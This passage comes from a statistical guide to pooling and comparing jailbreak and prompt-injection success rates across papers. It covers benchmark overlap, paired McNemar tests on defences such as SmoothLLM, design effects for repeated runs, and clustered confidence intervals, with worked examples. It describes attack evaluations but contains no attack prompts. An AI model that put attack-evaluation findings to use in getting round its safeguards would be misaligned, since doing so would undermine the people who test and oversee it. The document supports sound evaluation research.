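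Their simulations show that ignoring overlap can make larger meta-analyses less reliable. In one set, half the studies overlapped, sharing half their observations, and the true average effect was zero. A standard random-effects test at the 5% level wrongly found an effect in 11% of meta-analyses with 32 studies, 29% with 128 and 55% with 512. Their correction for overlap reduced this to about 6% at all three sizes. Applied to 578 estimates from 68 studies of public capital, the correction raised the standard error of the average from 0.008 to 0.013.

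The formula needs one change for attack papers. Bom and Rachinger treat a shared observation as the same piece of data in both studies, but two papers that share a prompt usually collect separate responses to it. The correlation should therefore be multiplied by $r$, the correlation between the two outcomes on a shared prompt:

$$c=r\,\frac{C}{\sqrt{N_AN_B}}.$$

If one paper uses all 520 AdvBench prompts and another uses 50 of them, the overlap term is $50/\sqrt{520\times50}=0.31$, and with $r=0.5$ the correlation is about 0.16. If both papers use all 520 prompts, the overlap term is 1 and the correlation is $r$. Leaving out $r$ would treat these two papers' results as perfectly correlated, and the method would fail unless the matrix also included some between-paper variance.

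Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2024) write in *Identification of the risk of overlap in meta-analyses* that there is no systematic solution to overlap in meta-analyses of observational studies when only aggregated data are available. Overlapping prompts are easier to detect in attack papers, because anyone can compare public prompt sets and count the shared items. But $r$ is still unknown without the outcomes, and the count doesn't cover shared models or judges. Bom and Rachinger acknowledge that their method addresses only overlapping samples, and suggest combining it with other methods where necessary.

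| Method | What it needs | How many benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate per benchmark | A rule for combining papers | Very wide intervals below about five |
| Multilevel model | Nested papers, or enough data to separate crossed groups | Unreliable below about ten |
| Robust variance, original | A benchmark label for each paper | Unreliable below about ten for an average, or 40 for explanatory variables |
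| Robust variance, corrected | The same labels | At least six with equal weights, more with unequal ones |
| Assumed covariance matrix | A plausible value of $c$ | Usable with one, but the result depends on $c$ |
| Overlap method | Counts of shared prompts and a plausible value of $r$ | Usable with one, but the result depends on $r$ |

The limits of five and ten for the first two methods are rough judgements based on the multipliers and intervals above. Even where one benchmark is enough for the calculation, the result describes only prompts like those in that benchmark.

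### Comparing two attacks on the same prompts

Shared prompts make an average less precise, but they usually make a comparison more precise. If two rates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $c$, their difference has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)=2\sigma^2(1-c).$$

If each rate has a standard error of 5 points and $c=0.6$, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 points if the attacks had been tested on separate sets of prompts. The error is smaller with a shared set because an unusually easy set raises both rates, and much of that error cancels in the subtraction.

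McNemar's test uses this pairing. Suppose attacks A and B are each tried once on the same 100 prompts, and A succeeds on 60 and B on 50. The outcomes might be as follows.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 86 prompts on which both attacks succeed or both fail don't favour either attack. The test considers only the other 14, of which A won 12 and B won 2. If the attacks were equally good, each of those prompts would be equally likely to go either way. With $n_A$ wins for A and $n_B$ for B, the test statistic is

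$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n_A+n_B}=\frac{(12-2)^2}{14}=7.1.$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this is fairly strong evidence that A is better ($p\approx0.008$). With only 14 prompts, an exact binomial calculation is safer, and it gives $p\approx0.013$.

The two success rates would be the same if both attacks succeeded on only 20 prompts, with A alone succeeding on 40 and B alone on 30. The statistic would then be $10^2/70=1.4$, which is not significant ($p\approx0.23$). An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, gives a statistic of 2.0 in both cases.

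Readers who have only the rates can still bound the statistic. If two attacks succeed on 60 and 50 of the same 100 prompts, both must have succeeded on between 10 and 50 of them. Exactly one attack succeeded on between 10 and 90, so the statistic lies between 1.1 and 10. The published rates therefore don't determine whether the ten-point difference is significant.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) state in *Breaking the Assumptions* that they used unpaired tests. They tested six models on the same 100 jailbreak prompts, with and without several defences, and gave Wilson intervals for some of their rates. With the SmoothLLM defence, the number of successful attacks fell from 56 to 49 on Granite 4.1 and rose from 24 to 38 on Phi-4. The unpaired tests gave $p\approx0.32$ for Granite and $p\approx0.03$ for Phi-4.

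| Model | Successes without and with the defence | Unpaired $\chi^2$ | Possible range of McNemar's $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 and 49 | 0.98 | 0.5 to 7.0 |
| Phi-4 | 24 and 38 | 4.58 | 3.2 to 14.0 |

For Phi-4, McNemar's statistic would stay above 3.84 if at least six prompts succeeded both with and without the defence. About nine would by chance if the two sets of outcomes were unrelated, so a paired test would probably strengthen this result. But it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons between models and defences, and Pratap and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. For Granite, a result that looks like noise could be a significant improvement under a paired test, but only if the defence let through almost no attacks that had failed without it.

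Pratap and colleagues write that their tests "treat prompts as independent and are therefore unpaired". But McNemar's test, which is paired, also treats different prompts as independent. Unpaired tests further assume that a prompt's outcome without the defence is unrelated to its outcome with it, which is unlikely when the same model receives the same harmful request both times. Pratap and colleagues released their evaluation records, so other researchers can run the paired test if the records identify each prompt.

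Researchers who copy a baseline's success rate from an earlier paper usually can't run McNemar's test, because they have their own outcome for every prompt but only a percentage for the older attack. Even a comparison on identical prompts loses the benefit of pairing unless the earlier researchers released their outcomes for each prompt.

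## Widening intervals when only summaries are available

An analyst who has only a paper's success rate and its numbers of prompts and runs can still widen the interval to account for repeated runs. The analyst keeps the observed rate but replaces the number of trials in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size.

### Paper D under different correlations

Paper D had 156 successes in 520 trials, a rate of 30%, from five runs of each of 104 prompts. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is $1+4\times0.5=3$ and the effective sample size is $520/3=173.3$. At a rate of 30%, that corresponds to 52 successes. (These numbers don't have to be whole, because the formula also works for fractions.) The centre and half-width are

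$$\frac{52+1.92}{173.3+3.84}=0.304,\qquad \frac{1.96}{173.3+3.84}\sqrt{173.3\times0.3\times0.7+0.96}=0.068,$$

so the interval runs from 23.7% to 37.2%.

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 26.2% to 34.1% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 260 | 24.8% to 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 173 | 23.7% to 37.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 108 | 22.2% to 39.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 104 | 22.0% to 39.4% |

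The studies of repeated runs suggested values of $\rho$ from about 0.25 to 0.95, so the interval calculated with $\rho=0$ is almost certainly too narrow for the population rate.

Setting $\rho=1$ makes the effective sample size equal to the number of prompts. The resulting interval is a good default because an analyst can calculate it without estimating $\rho$, since 104 unrelated prompts with five runs each carry at least as much information as 104 independent trials. If $\rho$ were 0.25, this interval would be over 50% wider than necessary but still narrow enough to be useful.

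### When the number of prompts is not a safe limit

The limit of 104 fails if the prompts themselves are related. Suppose they were 26 requests in four wordings each. Every trial would then share its prompt with four other trials and its request with another 15. If $\rho_w$ is the correlation between trials that use different wordings of the same request, the design effect is

$$1+4\rho+15\rho_w.$$

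With $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho_w=0.25$, the design effect is 6.75, so the effective sample size is 77 and the interval is 20.9% to 41.0%, which is wider than the supposed worst case. If all wordings of a request always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 26 and the interval would be 15.9% to 49.2%. An analyst should look for the number of distinct requests or templates and use it as the worst-case sample size. For benchmarks that cross user tasks with injected tasks, the worst-case sample size is the number of user tasks or the number of injected tasks, whichever is smaller.

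The limit also assumes that every prompt had the same number of runs. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, give a design effect for clusters of different sizes:

$$\xi=\frac{\sum n_i\left[1+(n_i-1)\rho\right]}{\sum n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of trials in cluster $i$. If paper D had run 52 prompts nine times and the other 52 once, it would still have 520 trials. But at $\rho=1$ the design effect would be 8.2 and the effective sample size would be 63, because half the prompts would account for 90% of the trials.

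### Effective sample sizes in survey statistics

Survey statisticians have long used this method because people from the same household or neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, modified the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval to use an effective sample size in surveys that find few positive cases, such as surveys of HIV infection. In what they call limited simulations, the modified interval had better coverage than intervals based on a normal curve, log-odds or a Poisson approximation.

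The same substitution works in the Wilson formula. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* defines the effective sample size as

$$n^*=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat p)},$$

where $\mathrm{var}(\hat p)$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for the clusters. If an attack paper prints a clustered standard error, an analyst can square it, put it into this formula and skip the guess about $\rho$.

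Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, described such Wilson-like intervals as "ad hoc". The Wilson formula comes from the binomial distribution, which clustered data don't follow. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains why the Wilson interval should still do better than the Wald interval. When a sample contains fewer cases of a rare event than expected, the estimated variance is usually too small as well, so the Wald interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate. The Wilson formula calculates the variance from each candidate value of the true rate, which removes most of this link between low estimates and narrow intervals, in clustered samples too.

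### Coverage with clustered data

Saha and colleagues compared 15 intervals on simulated clustered data. Their Wilson interval is the ordinary one with $n/\xi$ in place of $n$, and they estimated $\rho$ from each dataset. They simulated true rates from 5% to 50%, correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 19 to 100 clusters, with 10,000 datasets for each of the 180 combinations. The Wilson interval's median coverage was close to the intended 95%. The modified Clopper–Pearson interval was too cautious, with median coverage above 96%.

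Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) got less reassuring results in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. They simulated surveys with samples of 30 to 280 people, in clusters of up to seven, with correlations up to 0.25. When they estimated the effective sample size from the variation between the sampled clusters, every type of interval contained the true value too rarely. When they used the true effective sample size, all the types except the Wald interval did well. They concluded that the poor coverage came mainly from error in estimating the effective sample size, not from the choice of interval.

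Coverage improved when Franco and colleagues estimated a single $\rho$ for the whole population and put it into the design effect formula. Using a single $\rho$ is a simplification, and the resulting effective sample sizes were sometimes biased. With clusters of seven, a true rate of 10% and $\rho=0.25$, they averaged 33% too high. But they were also less noisy, and in samples of 200 with $\rho=0.25$, the typical error was 6% to 56% smaller than with the direct estimate. Coverage was still often too low with large clusters and high correlations. Franco and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

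These results support using the Wilson formula with an assumed $\rho$ if the analyst tries several values. But neither study tested correlations above 0.5, and repeated runs of a prompt are often more strongly correlated than that.

The evidence is weakest for designs with very few clusters. The smallest number Saha and colleagues tested was 19. Franco and colleagues tested designs with as few as about ten and excluded smaller ones because some variances would have been undefined. Short (2019), in *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion*, proposed a more cautious version of the Wilson interval for clustered data because existing methods could be improved for small samples. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* uses simulation to find limits that almost always guarantee the intended coverage and recommends a version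 based on the Wilson score.

A simpler correction multiplies the effective sample size by a factor from Korn and Graubard's work, which Franco and colleagues give as

$$\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2.$$

Here $t_{n-1}$ and $t_d$ are multipliers from the $t$ distribution, and $d$ is the number of clusters minus the number of strata. The factor allows for error in a variance estimated from few clusters. Rahman and Kim's eight versions of an attack had a pooled success rate of 40%, and their 160 trials gave an estimate about as precise as 11 independent trials would. With eight clusters and one stratum, $d$ is 7 and the factor is 0.70, which reduces the effective sample size to about 8 and widens the interval from 18–68% to 15–72%. For paper D's 104 prompts the factor would be 0.98, so the correction would hardly matter.

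### Papers that report 0% or 100%

When no attack succeeds, the formula for $n^*$ becomes zero divided by zero. According to R Documentation's page on *svyciprop*, a function for survey data, none of the function's methods works when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. Franco and colleagues set aside samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their coverage figures don't apply to such results.

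An analyst can still widen the interval by assuming a value for $\rho$. Suppose a paper runs 40 prompts five times each and reports no successes in 200 trials. The upper Wilson limit is 1.9% if the trials are independent, 5.4% if $\rho=0.5$ and 8.8% if $\rho=1$. The data contain no information about $\rho$, because all the runs had the same outcome. The analyst should therefore use 8.8%, the same limit as for paper E's 40 prompts with one run each. By the same rule, an upper limit below 1% requires at least 381 prompts, however many times each is run.

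### Widened variances in a random-effects model

To apply the correction to a pooled estimate, the analyst multiplies each paper's log-odds variance by its design effect. Paper D's variance is 0.009 for independent trials and 0.046 at $\rho=1$. The other four papers ran each prompt once, so their variances stay the same unless their prompts are related.

| Model for papers A to E | D as 520 trials | D as 104 trials |
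|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 38.0% (34.5% to 41.6%) | 47.2% (41.8% to 52.6%) |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 35.1% (15.0% to 62.5%) | 33.7% (11.9% to 65.7%) |
| Paule–Mandel with Hartung–Knapp | 30.1% (2.0% to 89.9%) | 30.1% (2.0% to 89.9%) |

The common-effect rate rises by nine points because paper D loses most of its weight. The random-effects results change much less. D's widened variance of 0.046 is still tiny compared with the between-paper variance of 1.37, so its random-effects weight hardly changes. If the between-paper variance had stayed at 1.37, the DerSimonian–Laird interval would have been 14.9% to 62.6%. The actual interval changes more only because the method re-estimates the between-paper variance with the new common-effect weights, which raises it to 1.97.

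The pooled result can also stay nearly the same when the papers report fairly similar rates. Suppose three papers each ran 104 prompts five times and reported 25%, 30% and 35%. Treating the runs as independent gives an $I^2$ of 84% and a pooled interval of 24.6% to 35.8%. With a design effect of 5, $I^2$ falls to 19%, but the pooled interval barely changes, to 24.7% to 36.1%. The three rates are as far apart as before, so a larger estimate of sampling error means a smaller estimate of the real differences between papers. The three papers may therefore have nearly the same true rate.

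The pooled interval widens most when the papers agree closely. If the three rates were 29%, 30% and 31%, the estimated between-paper variance would be zero both before and after widening, and the pooled margin of error would grow from 2.3 to 5.1 points.

An analyst fitting a binomial mixed model can divide both the successes and the trials by the design effect. For paper D at $\rho=1$, this gives 31.2 successes in 104 trials. Franco and colleagues note that likelihood methods such as those in R allow fractional counts. None of these adjustments accounts for correlation between papers that share a benchmark.

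### What outcomes by prompt would add

Suppose paper D also reported that 26 prompts succeeded in all five runs, 26 succeeded once and 52 never succeeded. That makes 156 successes, as before. If every prompt had a 30% chance of success in every run, we would expect only about 17 prompts to fail in all five runs.

Saha and colleagues estimate $\rho$ from such data by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation within them. For $r$ runs per prompt, the estimate is

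$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(r-1)W},$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the mean squares between and within prompts from an analysis of variance. For these data, $B=0.858$ and $W=0.05$, so $\hat\rho=0.76$. The clustered standard error is 4.0 points, the effective sample size is 128 and the Wilson interval is 22.8% to 38.4%. Paper D's researchers could also resample whole prompts with a cluster bootstrap.

With outcomes from several papers, an analyst can extend the kind of mixed model that Keller and colleagues used, so that it includes papers as well as prompts. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance of success on prompt $j$ in paper $i$, the model is

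$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\mu+u_i+a_j,$$

with a separate effect for each paper ($u_i$) and each prompt ($a_j$). When two papers use the same prompt, they share its effect, so the model also accounts for correlation from a shared benchmark.

A Bayesian hierarchical model adds prior distributions for the unknown quantities. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues tested on clustered questions, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The calculation draws many candidate pairs of values for the overall rate and the spread between clusters, then weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of successes in every cluster. Of the methods they compared, only this one had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

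The test favoured that model because the simulated data came from the model's own prior distributions. Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist methods for such data, so they tested only the ordinary Wilson interval. Their results therefore don't show how the clustered version, which Saha and colleagues had published ten years earlier, compares. Researchers who prefer ready-made software should check how well it has been tested. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package called evalstats but acknowledges that it doesn't report a validation of the package's intervals for repeated runs.

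### Grouping prompts by similarity

Hierarchical models require prompts to be grouped. Some, such as the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES, use known task labels. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) instead converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and automatically clusters prompts whose embeddings are close. Its model estimates the number of clusters from the data and gives every prompt in a cluster the same success probability.

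One study tested a clustered model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. One of the sets covered latent injection, in which other text contains hidden instructions. The study ran each set 25 times on each of two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The clustered model reduced errors in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

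Most of the clustered model's intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones, even though it treats the data as containing fewer independent samples. For one attack on Mamba, the ordinary estimate was 31%, with an interval of 22% to 40%, while the clustered model gave 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. The clustered model averages the success probabilities of the clusters in the benchmark and leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters were drawn. Its intervals therefore describe the benchmark rate, with each cluster counted equally, and are too narrow for a population of prompts.

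The intervals may be too narrow even for the benchmark. When the researchers used hand-labelled clusters for the same attack, the model's estimate was 20%, well outside the interval of 24% to 28%. The assumption of one success probability per cluster is also doubtful for attacks, since Rahman and Kim's five paraphrases of one attack had success rates from 0% to 100%.

### What a paper should print

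A paper can make its results usable for pooling without releasing every outcome. The examples below use paper D, except the last row, which uses the earlier comparison of attacks A and B on 100 prompts.

| What to print | Example | What readers can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, scored trials and missing trials | 156, 520 and 0 | The rate and its possible range |
| Prompts, runs per prompt and attempt budget | 104, 5 and one try | The interval for $\rho=1$ |
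| Number of prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes | 52, 26, 0, 0, 0 and 26 | $\rho$ and the clustered standard error |
| Successes and trials for each group of related prompts | One line per request or template | A standard error that allows for related prompts |
| Judge's errors on human-labelled responses | Missed successes and false alarms, with sample sizes | Sensitivity and specificity |
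| For two attacks, prompts on which both, only A, only B or neither succeeded | 48, 12, 2 and 38 | McNemar's test |

Readers can also use the six numbers in the third row to convert success rates between small attempt budgets, if the runs are independent for each prompt. Half of paper D's prompts succeeded at least once in five runs, so the five-try rate is 50%. If a prompt succeeded in only one of its five runs, a random pair of those runs has a 40% chance of including the success. The two-try rate is therefore $(26+0.4\times26)/104=35\%$.
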